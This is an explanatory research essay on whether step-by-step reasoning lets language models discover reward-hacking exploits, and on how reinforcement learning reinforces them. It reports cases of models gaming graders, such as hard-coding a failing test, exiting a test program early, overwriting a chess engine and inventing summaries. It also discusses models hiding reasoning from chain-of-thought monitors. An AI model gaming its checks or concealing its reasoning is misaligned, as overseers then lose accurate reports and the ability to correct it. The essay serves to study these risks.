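# Does step-by-step reasoning let AI models find exploits they would otherwise miss?

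## The claim that reasoning opens up exploits, and the rival claim

An exploit is an unintended way to score well on a task, one that the task's designers would not want. An AI system that uses exploits is said to be reward hacking, which many papers call specification gaming. In an early example, a program steering a boat in a computer race learned to circle and collect power-ups instead of finishing the course. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now alter the tests that check their code, or copy an answer that the scoring program has already computed.

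Researchers disagree about where such exploits come from. Some think a model finds many of them by reasoning step by step in writing, and would otherwise miss them. Others think training on a flawed score produces exploits whether or not the model writes down a plan. The answer matters for oversight because people can read a written plan far more easily than a habit stored in a network's weights.

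### Graders, training and written reasoning

A grader is whatever assigns the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual kinds: a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, a second AI model acting as judge, or a mechanical check such as a test suite. All of them reduce a complex goal to a number, so different behaviours can earn the same score. For example, a checker that sees only the final answer gives equal credit to a derivation and a lucky guess.

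In reinforcement learning, the model makes many complete attempts at a task (rollouts), the grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. This tendency to reinforce rewarded behaviour, whatever produced it, is called selection pressure. Code suits this kind of training because a test suite can score an attempt without a person looking at it.

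A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before it answers or acts. Each later pass takes this text as input, so the model can build on intermediate results it has already written. Deliberation here means this written, multi-step reasoning, not computation inside a single pass. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 are reasoning-trained models, meaning that their developers used reinforcement learning to make them write chains of thought that lead to rewarded answers. Many such models also have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much chain of thought they write.

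### A task with one wrong test

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built test settings in which a model can exploit flawed scoring. In one, a model has three tries at a programming problem. After each try it sees the expected and actual output of every test, but one test expects a wrong answer. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that a file it had to summarise was empty. It read the scoring script, saw that the script checked only the format, and invented a summary.

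For example, a model might have to write a function that returns the number of days in any month of any year. Ten tests check the function, but one wrongly expects 29 days for February 1900, when a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A scoring script runs the test program and awards 1 if the program ends with the signal for success and 0 otherwise, so a correct function scores 0. The model can read the script, and after a failed try it sees which test failed.

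At least three exploits score 1. The forgotten rule is a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year, which a model might write by honest mistake. It passes all ten tests if no other test uses a year like 2100. The special case is a correct function with one extra line that returns 29 for February 1900. In the early exit, the model's file ends the test program with the signal for success before any test has run. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, lists special-casing and exiting early among the known ways to cheat a test suite.

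### The argument from reasoning

The argument that reasoning opens up exploits has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Some exploits take several dependent steps to find, each of which needs the result of the one before.
2. One forward pass can carry out only a few such steps.
3. A chain of thought removes that limit, because each pass can start from results that earlier passes wrote down.
4. A chain of thought also lets the model work out what the grader checks, and so where a high score and a good solution come apart.
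5. Therefore deliberation makes more exploits reachable.

The early exit illustrates premise 1. The model has to read the script, notice that only the closing signal counts, realise that the test program loads the model's file before running any tests, see that code in that file can end the program, and write a line that does so with the right signal. The exploit fails if any of these five steps is missing. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) provides experimental support for premise 2, reporting a low limit on the number of planning steps that models discover and execute within one pass. Premise 3 rests largely on theory, including *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) and the results collected in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

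In the conclusion, an exploit is "reachable" if the model produces it often enough for it to turn up in a realistic number of attempts. The small research runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) each contain 76,800 attempts. In a run of that size, an exploit with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt would appear about 77 times, while one with a one-in-ten-million chance per attempt would have less than a 1% chance of appearing at all.

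An exploit becomes harder to reach as it requires more dependent steps, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose a model that writes code without a plan gets each of the five steps in the early-exit exploit right one time in twenty, given that it got the earlier ones right. It then produces the exploit about once in 3.2 million attempts. If reasoning raises each chance to one half, it produces the exploit about once in 32 attempts. These numbers are invented, but they show why a moderate gain at each step could matter much more for long exploits than for short ones.

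Some suggestive evidence supports premise 4. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 hacked more than 43 times as often on one set of tasks as on another. o3 could see the whole scoring function on the tasks with the higher rate, which METR offered as a possible reason for the difference. But METR also noted that those tasks may have been harder and that the software around the model differed between the two sets.

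A model may not need a separate chain of thought to find an exploit, which weakens the argument that reasoning opens up exploits. It may have seen the early exit in its training data and recall it. An agent (a model that runs commands and reads the results over many turns) also gets intermediate results from the computer. Once the feedback shows 29 for February 1900, working out the special case takes hardly any deduction. A model can also reason in code comments when its official chain of thought is off.

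### The argument from selection

The rival argument starts from the training process and leaves open what goes on in the model.

1. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that leads to a high score more frequent, whatever produced the behaviour.
2. A model's attempts vary, and a training run contains a great many of them.
3. Where the grader has a flaw, some of that variation scores well by accident.
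4. Training then repeats the accident, and later variations that pay better can build on it.
5. Therefore training can find an exploit and fix it in the model without a plan at any point.

A model that always remembers the century rule always scores 0. A model that sometimes forgets it scores 1 only on those attempts, so training pushes it toward forgetting. This can happen without the model representing the grader or detecting that a test is wrong. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) states the general principle in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations in the network that influence what the model does. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes earns reward. Where reward counts tests passed, a drive to pass only the correct tests earns less than a drive to pass the erroneous ones as well.

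Older AI systems found exploits without writing a chain of thought. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes the boat and two other examples: a digital claw that fooled a human observer by hovering in front of a ball instead of grasping it, and a simulated body that used a bug in the simulator to scoot along the ground instead of walking. As METR points out, the boat's program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for, so it could not have known that it was cheating.

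These cases don't show how far a model can get by accident. Lyu and colleagues note that training can reinforce a pattern only if the model produces it and the grader rewards it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* accepts that many current models probably finish training without hacks that the reward would have favoured, because they never tried them. The early exit also poses a problem for premise 4, since four of its five steps earn no reward.

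Here the two arguments are compatible. Step-by-step reasoning may produce the first successful exploit, and selection during training may then make it common. The remaining dispute is over how many of the exploits that matter models would have found without reasoning, and whether the written reasoning still contributes once training has made an exploit routine.

### Accidents then, plans now

The claim that reasoning opens up exploits draws much of its appeal from an observed change in how models hack. In the April 2025 post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, the AI safety researcher Kei Nishimura-Gasparian wrote that narrow systems used to find hacks by accident, through random exploration, and that these hacks were either simple or took a long time to learn. According to the post, recent models often reason about how people evaluate them and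 then take several deliberate steps to raise their score. When told to beat a strong chess engine, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes replaced the engine with a dummy or overwrote the board with a winning position. In another experiment, o1-preview had to speed up a script that trains a model further. After a few failures, it made the script copy an existing model and add random noise to simulate the training.

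The post offers two explanations. One is more reinforcement learning, which may teach models to persist, look for unlikely solutions and pay attention to how evaluation works. It also directly rewards hacking wherever a training task has a flawed score. The other is greater capability, since many of the new hacks would have been too difficult for any model before 2024, even one inclined to try them.

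Neither explanation attributes the exploits to written reasoning itself. Reasoning-trained models differ from their predecessors in all these respects, so striking cases alone cannot show which difference led to the exploits. The collected cases may also overrepresent planned exploits, because a model that announces its cheat is easier to catch than one that just writes the forgotten rule. Nishimura-Gasparian listed comparing reasoning models with the models they were trained from as work still to do.

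### Use, training and persistence

People who argue about exploits often conflate three questions: which exploits a fixed model can find when someone uses it, which ones turn up over many training rollouts, and which ones persist in the model after training has rewarded them.

Most published cases come from models in use rather than in training. A model that cheats on one of METR's tasks receives no reward for it, and METR attributes the cheating to something the model learned earlier, in training environments that resembled the test. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a flawed training reward from gaming a task in use, and shows that each can occur without the other. A reward model that favours flattery can train a model to flatter, even if that model never cheats on a test. Conversely,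 models have started gaming tasks after training on documents about reward hacking, and even after training in which every outcome label was correct.

Experiments that remove a model's reasoning are hard to interpret because an exploit can persist without the reasoning that produced it. Suppose that early in training, a model used its chain of thought to work out how to special-case a failing test, and was then rewarded for doing so thousands of times. It may now special-case any failing test immediately, without reasoning. Removing its chain of thought would leave the exploit in place, even though the exploit might never have arisen without one. Gui interprets the cheating of current coding agents in roughly this way, as a learned shortcut. A model may also have learned something different from what its behavior suggests. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes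 that a penalty for refusing to hard-code a wrong answer might teach a model that its developers want hard-coding. That model should stop if the developers convince it otherwise, whereas a model that is only trying to pass the tests might continue.

### Being able and being willing

When METR asked o3 whether a cheating plan it had just produced fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten. Of the 467 cheating episodes in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), 97% contained reasoning that recognised the conflict between the test and the specification. These models did not cheat out of confusion about the task. However, a model may recognise the conflict in its reasoning without needing that reasoning to exploit it, so the 97% figure is little help in judging whether reasoning lets models find exploits they would otherwise miss.

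Capable models also differ in their willingness to use exploits. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero (a sibling of R1). The available shortcuts included skipping a verification step, which takes little skill, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely unwilling than unable to take them.

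Reasoning can make a model more or less willing to use exploits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues argue that if exploits are a kind of reflex and models mostly reason in well-behaved ways, exploit rates should fall with more reasoning, because the model has a chance to reconsider. Rates should rise if exploits are purposeful. They chose settings in which cheating needs little ability so that they could compare weak and strong models. Their measurements are therefore useful for studying willingness, but much less so for studying whether reasoning makes models capable of difficult exploits.

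### What each claim predicts

The two claims' predictions differ most clearly for exploits that are too long for one forward pass. Nishimura-Gasparian's post proposed penalising a model for writing about such an exploit, to test whether it drops the exploit or learns to hide the reasoning in code. The table gives this and other comparisons, with each claim in its strong form.

| Comparison | If exploits depend on deliberation | If selection is enough |
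|---|---|---|
| The same model at higher reasoning effort | More exploits, chiefly long ones | Little change, or fewer if the model reconsiders a habit |
| Training without a chain of thought | Short exploits appear, long ones do not | Long exploits appear too, sooner where partial versions pay |
| Removing the chain of thought after training | Long exploits fail | Learned exploits survive |
| Penalising written mention of the exploit | The model drops long exploits or disguises the reasoning | The exploit continues without mention |
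| A new grader with an unfamiliar flaw | The model reads the grader and fits an exploit to it | The model repeats what paid in training, even where it no longer pays |

Reasoning training adds both deliberation and selection pressure, so exploit rates should rise after it under either claim. The table therefore leaves that result out. The third row needs care because a model that still uses an exploit after its reasoning is removed may have needed to write out the steps when it first found the exploit, even if it no longer does.

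## How much a model can work out in one forward pass

The two claims differ most over exploits that take too many steps to work out in one forward pass, so it matters how many steps a model can do in one pass. Theory gives only a loose upper limit. Experiments suggest the limit is much lower for strategies that a model has to discover for itself.

### Why layers limit dependent steps

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that keep a list of numbers for every token. Each layer updates each token's list, using what the layer below computed for that token and the tokens before it. A layer updates all the lists in parallel, so a model can compare many parts of a long prompt at once. But a result computed in layer 20 is available only from layer 21 upward. A step that needs an earlier step's result has to happen in a higher layer, so the number of layers limits how many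 such steps the model can do in one forward pass.

A longer prompt does not remove this limit. A later token can draw on earlier ones, but information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. At layer 21, for example, the later token can use only what layer 20 produced for the earlier tokens.

A transformer can send information from its later layers back to its earlier ones by writing a token. The final layer's output determines the token, and the first layer reads it on the next pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes this as the only way for information to travel in that direction. One token carries very little information, but a string of tokens can record an intermediate result.

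For example, a model might be given five coloured cups in a row and a list of swaps, and asked for the final order. If it writes down the order after each swap, it has only one easy step to do at a time, but if it must answer immediately, it has to get through the whole list within its layers. It can save steps by merging the swaps in pairs, all in parallel, then merging the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on until one is left. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds of merging. Each round depends on the one before, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the network has layers.

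### What the theorems establish

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering, relative to the input length n.

- With no written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input gets. This probably excludes the cup problem, and also the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.
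- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n, the gain is small at most. Merrill and Sabharwal had found no concrete problem on which so few steps would help.
- With a number of steps proportional to n, a transformer can simulate any machine that has a fixed number of internal states and reads its input once. The cup problem is of this kind.
- If the number of steps can grow as a power of n, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual mathematical standard for "efficiently".

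The proof uses written tokens as the working memory of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A transformer can reproduce t steps of such a machine by writing about t tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce what a transformer does with t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* obtains a similar result for transformers whose arithmetic has a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. Without a chain of thought, these transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, an even smaller class whose circuits cannot take a majority vote. Writing out T steps lets them compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. The same researchers trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, which is well suited to parallel computation, needed very few layers.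 For composing permutations (as with the cups), repeated squaring and evaluating a logic circuit, a few layers were enough with a chain of thought, but without one the models needed many layers or failed completely.

Letting a model write more steps also keeps expanding the range of problems it can solve. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that even a slight increase, such as from n steps to n^1.01, makes some new problems solvable. Their proof works only when the number of steps is at least the length of the input, so it does not cover a short plan written after a long prompt.

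Several of the limits on transformers without a chain of thought depend on unproven but widely believed conjectures that certain classes of problem are distinct. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised form of attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. Their upper limits on what transformers can compute need fewer idealisations.

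More importantly for the study of exploits, the theorems apply only as inputs grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, so they don't rule out any particular task of a particular size. A 100-layer network that managed one round of merging per layer could, in principle, handle more swaps than any prompt could hold. The theorems also don't predict what a model will learn, since a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. They support the premise that one pass can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps, but they don't show that the number is small.

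### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring the limit for a specific network by its opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through an intermediate result that a person could read. They break the network down into simple operations on one or two numbers and count the operations along the longest path. Multiplying four numbers, each by its own weight, adds one to the depth because the multiplications happen in parallel. Summing the four products adds two, one for adding them in pairs and one for adding the two results.

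Formally, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size condition rules out a circuit that stores the answer to every possible input. Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limits ranged from 4,490 sequential operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. They barely depend on the length of the text; doubling it adds 8 operations for the smallest model.

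Any such measure depends on what counts as readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count text as readable if it comes from a model that first learned to predict human writing, even if later training has made its reasoning harder to follow. By this standard, a whole attempt has the same opaque serial depth as a single pass, however many tokens the model writes. Redwood Research, where they work, found no openly available reasoning model with a depth above 17,000.

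A depth in the thousands counts single operations, such as additions. Even a simple step of reasoning, like looking up which test failed, takes many of these, so the figure doesn't mean that a model can take thousands of steps of reasoning in one pass. The figure also describes what the architecture would permit with any possible weights, so finding out what trained models do in one pass requires an experiment.

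### The star-graph experiment

*The Depth Ceiling*, published in April 2026, uses a puzzle in which the number of dependent steps can be set exactly. The puzzle is based on a star graph, which has a central node and several branches of equal length. Each node has a random number as its label. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links, along with the labels of the central node and the node at the end of one branch. It has to name the first node on the way from the centre to that end.

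Near the centre all the branches look the same, so there is no shortcut. The natural method is to start at the far end and follow the links back to the centre one node at a time, with each lookup depending on the result of the one before. The model had to answer straight away, so it had to do the whole trace inside the network.

The researchers trained the models only on the final answer. Each training run used a single branch length, so a model could not start with short branches and work up to longer ones. They counted a model as successful at a given depth if it beat random guessing by a margin that luck would produce less than once in 100,000 tries.

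| Model | Examples | Greatest depth learned |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3, in the prompt | 7 |

GPT-5.4 reached five steps with no examples in the prompt and seven with three examples. Its accuracy had already dropped before the seven-step limit, and at six steps its average score was 63% of the way from guessing to perfect.

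Increasing the small transformer from eight layers to 32 did not get it past three steps, so the obstacle seems to lie more in training than in the architecture. Models first learned to name any node next to the centre, which does no better than guessing. They then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance for the rest of training. Where the small transformer succeeded on graphs with several branches, its lower layers attended to the end of the branch and its higher layers to nodes closer to the centre. This would be expected if each step of the trace has to happen in a higher layer than the one before.

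The figures for the larger models are uncertain. GPT-4o trained on only 100 examples, and outside researchers could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so seven is a minimum for what that model could learn. The researchers doubt that more data alone would change the limit much, because the failures were abrupt and the open models also failed with far more examples. Star graphs are also only one kind of problem. Ordinary code contains many hints about what to look at next, which might let a model skip steps.

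### Discovering a strategy and executing it

A model could carry out a longer strategy than it could discover in training. After training on five-step graphs, the best models could also solve longer ones they had never seen. *The Depth Ceiling* gives eight steps as the limit of this generalisation, although its detailed results put GPT-4o above chance at nine. But models trained directly on graphs of six, seven or eight steps, where only a complete strategy would improve their answers, never did better than guessing.

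Other training methods overcame this obstacle. In one, researchers taught the small transformer to write out the trace, then removed the written steps one at a time. It could then solve six-step graphs with two branches in a single pass, twice the depth it had learned to handle unaided. *The Depth Ceiling* also discusses earlier work in which even small transformers, trained on a mix of shallow and deep problems, learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in one pass.

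With written reasoning, the large open models solved graphs of 20 steps, the greatest depth tried, after only about 20 training updates. The researchers supplied the correct written traces, so the models learned a demonstrated method and did not have to invent it. The result shows that writing makes a long strategy easy to learn and carry out. It doesn't show whether a model that is free to write would come up with the strategy itself, which is the question that matters for exploits.

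Because of this gap between discovery and execution, a model could keep using an exploit after it stops writing out the reasoning that led to it. The low limit on discovery also depends on the training signal being all-or-nothing. If training tasks include both easy and hard versions of an exploit, a model could learn the easy versions first and extend them, as in the earlier work with mixed depths. A model couldn't build up to the early exit in the leap-year example this way, because the first four steps earn no reward.

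### Three minutes without writing

Star graphs test one kind of reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a June 2026 paper by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, covers a much wider range. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and tool use. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to keep the models from writing any reasoning before answering.

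For each question, the team measured or estimated how long a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate to find the human time at which that rate was 50%. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes. The figure has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. An earlier analysis of software tasks, in which models could reason in writing, found a doubling time of 182 days. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which they say has produced most gains since GPT-4. If the slower trend continues, models would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

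A second measure was the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning-trained model, needed for the same questions. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 solved half of the questions for which o3-mini's shortest successful attempt out of eight took about 1,500 tokens. A stronger model therefore did not need much of what o3-mini wrote, which suggests that the length of a chain of thought is a poor guide to how many dependent steps a task requires.

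The human times are approximate, and for some benchmarks they are estimates by another model, Claude Opus 4.7, because the team had no measurements. Some questions also test recall more than reasoning. But answering without reasoning is unfamiliar to a reasoning-trained model, so better prompting might have raised the scores.

Three minutes of human work can't be converted into a number of steps, because a person might spend that time on sums that a network does in parallel, or on remembering something that a network retrieves at once. This is how GPT-5.5 can handle three-minute questions even though GPT-5.4, a slightly older model, failed to trace eight links. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough to choose among several visible options or to notice that a situation looks like a test, but probably not to make complex long-term plans.

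### Newer models may have a higher limit

The limit also rises as models improve. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models reason better without a chain of thought when initial training makes them better at predicting text, and some architecture changes also improve this reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that better text prediction is linked to better reasoning without a chain of thought.

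Some designs weaken the bound. A looped transformer runs the text through the same layers several times before it chooses a token, so its depth grows with the number of loops. The design in *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) goes further by feeding the numbers from the top layer back to the bottom along with each written token, so a chain of hidden computation can continue from one token to the next.

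OpenAI may already use something like this. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the company's GPT-6 Astra model but made it reveal less of its thinking. draganover mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer. Redwood Research says that the cause of Astra's less readable reasoning is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture. The star-graph results come from older models, so they may understate what Astra and its successors can do in one pass.

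### Sorting exploits by depth

Many familiar exploits need very few dependent steps. The counts in the table are rough because a reasoning step has no exact size. They apply only if the model already has the relevant files or feedback in its context.

| Exploit | Dependent steps | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten leap-year rule | 0 | Nothing about the grader; an honest mistake is enough |
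| Special case for February 1900 | 2 | Which output the failed test expects; a line that returns it |
| Copying a stored answer | 2 | That the scoring program has already computed the answer; how to return it |
| Invented summary of an empty file | 3 | That the file is empty; that the script checks only the format; a text that fits the format |
| Copied model with added noise | About 4 | That only the finished model counts; that an existing one would pass; that an exact copy would look suspicious; how to disguise it |
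| Early exit | 5 | What the script rewards; when the model's file loads; that code in it can end the program; that ending it skips the tests; which signal to send |

Most of these exploits are shallow enough for one forward pass, even by the cautious standard of the star graphs. The special case is close to the kind of decision that Ward and colleagues consider feasible without a chain of thought, since the feedback practically shows the value to return. The limit on depth is therefore no reason to expect a model to need written reasoning for such exploits.

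The early exit is a borderline case because it takes five steps, the greatest depth that GPT-4o learned on star graphs. But the steps are hard to compare. Tracing a branch means repeating one operation, whereas each step of the early exit is different and requires knowledge of how programs run. That could make the exploit harder to discover, but it could also make it easier, because models have read a lot of code in which programs end early. Experiments that vary an exploit's difficulty provide more direct evidence than star graphs.

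Some exploits require more steps than the measured limit. Suppose a scoring program has a flaw that shows up only when a reader follows a value through 20 function calls, each of which changes the value in a way that depends on the previous call. Finding that flaw by reading the code resembles solving a 20-step star graph, which the models in *The Depth Ceiling* could do only by writing out the steps.

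### What an agent writes without a chain of thought

Real agents are rarely limited to a single forward pass, as a model is when it answers a multiple-choice question with one token. An agent with its chain of thought switched off still writes commands, file names and code, often thousands of tokens in total, and on each later pass it can read everything it has written so far.

An agent can find the early exit without working through all five steps in a single forward pass. It might begin by printing the scoring script, which takes no plan because coding agents routinely inspect the files around them. The script is then part of its input. Next, it opens the test program and sees that the program loads the agent's own file first. When it writes that file, both facts it needs are in its input, and it can produce, one token at a time, the line that ends the program.

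An agent can also use the computer to do part of the reasoning. To find out what a value becomes after 20 function calls, it can add a line that prints the value and run the program. Redwood Research does not count such a computer as part of the AI system, so a model's measured depth can stay the same while the agent gains a great deal of serial computation.

Ordinary output, however, is less suited to storing intermediate results than a chain of thought. In the theorems, a written token can hold whatever the computation needs next. An agent's command also has to work as a command, and it has no obvious place to record the conclusion that only the closing signal counts. The agent has to work that out again from the script whenever it matters, which is feasible if the inference is short. If it is long, the agent needs to store it elsewhere, such as in a comment or a variable name. Ward and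 colleagues also point out that a model could learn to encode reasoning in innocuous-looking text, and so do more hidden work than their tests measure.

The depth limit therefore applies mainly to exploits requiring a long inference that neither the agent's actions nor the computer's replies break into parts. Even when a model can't work out such an exploit in one forward pass, it might come across it by accident in training.

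## How reinforcement learning finds exploits that nobody planned

Reinforcement learning can make an exploit habitual only if the model first tries it by chance and it scores better than the model's usual attempts. Simple algebra shows how much each condition matters, and why a model is so unlikely to stumble on an exploit that takes many separate choices.

### The push on a rare exploit

Suppose a model either uses a particular exploit on a task, with probability p, or attempts the task honestly. One adjustable number, θ (theta), sets this probability through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The chance of the exploit is 1 in 2 at θ = 0, about 1 in 250 at θ = −5.5, and about 1 in 160,000 at θ = −12. A real model has billions of adjustable numbers, but it turns them into probabilities in a similar way.

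Let D be the exploit's average score minus the average score of an honest attempt. The model's expected score is then the honest average plus pD. Training moves θ in the direction that raises the expected score, in proportion to the slope. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the push on θ is

p(1 − p)D.

If the model uses the exploit half the time, the push is 0.25D. If it uses the exploit once in 1,000 attempts, the push is about 0.001D, which is about 250 times weaker, even though the exploit earns the same reward.

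Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For any input, the expected push shrinks towards zero as the rewards of the model's likely outputs become more alike, even if all those rewards are far below the best possible. Raising the learning rate or making the model's outputs more random did not solve the problem in their experiments.

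The formula gives an average over many attempts. When the model uses the exploit and earns a reward, the algorithm raises θ in proportion to 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare exploit. When the model makes an honest attempt, θ changes only in proportion to p, which is close to 0. The probability of a rare exploit therefore hardly changes until an attempt happens to contain it, and then θ gets a nearly full-sized update.

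### Scoring attempts in groups

Many reasoning-trained models learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt gets a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines an attempt's "advantage" as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

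When every reward is 0 or 1, the advantage depends only on s, the share of attempts that succeed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) derived it as √((1 − s)/s) for a success and −√(s/(1 − s)) for a failure. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, and each of the seven failures has an advantage of about −0.38. (Lyu and colleagues' software computes the standard deviation slightly differently, which gives 2.47 for the success.) If four of the eight succeed, each success has an advantage of only 1.

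GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a lone success, but it doesn't help produce one. If all honest attempts score 0, the average push on a rare exploit, including groups in which the exploit never appears, is about 2.65p, which is still proportional to p.

The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, because every advantage is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model and every attempt failed.

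The same thing happens when honest attempts already score 1, because D is then zero and an exploit that also scores 1 gains nothing. If honest attempts succeed half the time, an exploit that always works gains something, but less than it would on a task where they always fail. The leap-year task from the first section gives an exploit the most to gain, since a correct function always scores 0.

One exploit can also keep training from reinforcing another. Once the model special-cases February 1900 on every attempt, they all score 1, so exiting early has no advantage on that task. Training could still reinforce the early exit on tasks where special-casing fails, for example because the model can't see the expected outputs. A training run may therefore produce only the easiest exploit that works, even if harder ones exist.

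Mroueh's analysis also shows that an ideal update only reweights answers the reference model could already give. For a given question, the update multiplies the reference model's probability of every rewarded answer by one common factor, and that of every unrewarded answer by a smaller one, regardless of how the model reached the answer. Rewarded answers therefore keep their relative proportions. If the reference model omits the century rule a thousand times as often as it exits early, the updated model does too. This result assumes a network that can represent any mixture of answers. In a real network, answers share weights, so rewarding one also makes similar ones more likely, and training can move towards answers that the original model almost never gave.

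### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose an exploit needs four choices that nothing in the prompt suggests, such as opening the scoring script or placing code where it will run before the tests. Without written reasoning, the model makes each choice one time in 20, so it produces the exploit with probability (1/20)⁴, or once in 160,000 attempts. If reasoning raises the chance of each choice to one in four, the model produces the exploit once in 256 attempts.

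The table shows how often, on average, the exploit would appear before training changes its frequency. It also covers an exploit that needs eight such choices. Each training step in Lyu and colleagues' runs has 256 attempts, and a whole run has 76,800.

| Attempts | Four choices, no reasoning | Four choices, with reasoning | Eight choices, no reasoning | Eight choices, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
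| 256 | 0.0016 | 1 | 0.00000001 | 0.004 |
| 76,800 | 0.48 | 300 | 0.000003 | 1.2 |
| 10 million | 62 | 39,000 | 0.0004 | 150 |

Without reasoning, the four-choice exploit appears an average of 0.48 times in a run of 76,800 attempts, so the run has about a 38% chance of containing it at least once. It would appear about 62 times in ten million attempts, so a larger run can make up for the lack of reasoning. The eight-choice exploit would almost certainly not appear even once in ten million attempts without reasoning. Reasoning makes the four-choice exploit 625 times as frequent and the eight-choice exploit about 390,000 times as frequent.

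Ten million attempts is a realistic order of magnitude. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. But a model can only find a flaw by attempting tasks that have it. R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times, making 16 attempts at each question per pass, or about 26 attempts at an average question. A flaw in one question would have to be very easy to exploit to show up in 26 attempts, whereas the model would have millions of attempts at exploiting a flaw in a scoring script that all the questions share. Training is therefore more likely to find general exploits like the early exit, which works wherever the same script does the scoring. Special-casing February 1900 helps on only one task, although a habit of special-casing whichever test fails can help on many.

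The model also needs more than a single appearance to learn the exploit. Suppose each rewarded example raises θ by 0.01, which makes a rare exploit about 1% more frequent. To reach an even chance, the exploit needs about 1,200 rewarded examples without reasoning, where it starts at 1 in 160,000, and about 550 with reasoning, where it starts at 1 in 256. That is only about a factor of two, but each early example takes far longer to appear without reasoning, so the whole process takes about 16 million attempts on average, compared with about 26,000 with reasoning. After ten million attempts without reasoning, the exploit would still turn up only about once in 60,000. Such a slow start is realistic, since the first patterns to take hold in Lyu and colleagues' runs had each earned several hundred rewards by then.

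These figures depend heavily on the starting chances. If a model without reasoning made each choice one time in ten instead of one in 20, the four-choice exploit would appear 1,000 times in ten million attempts. This arithmetic doesn't establish which real exploits are reachable, but the longer an exploit is, the more the chance of each choice matters compared with the number of attempts.

### When the choices are not independent

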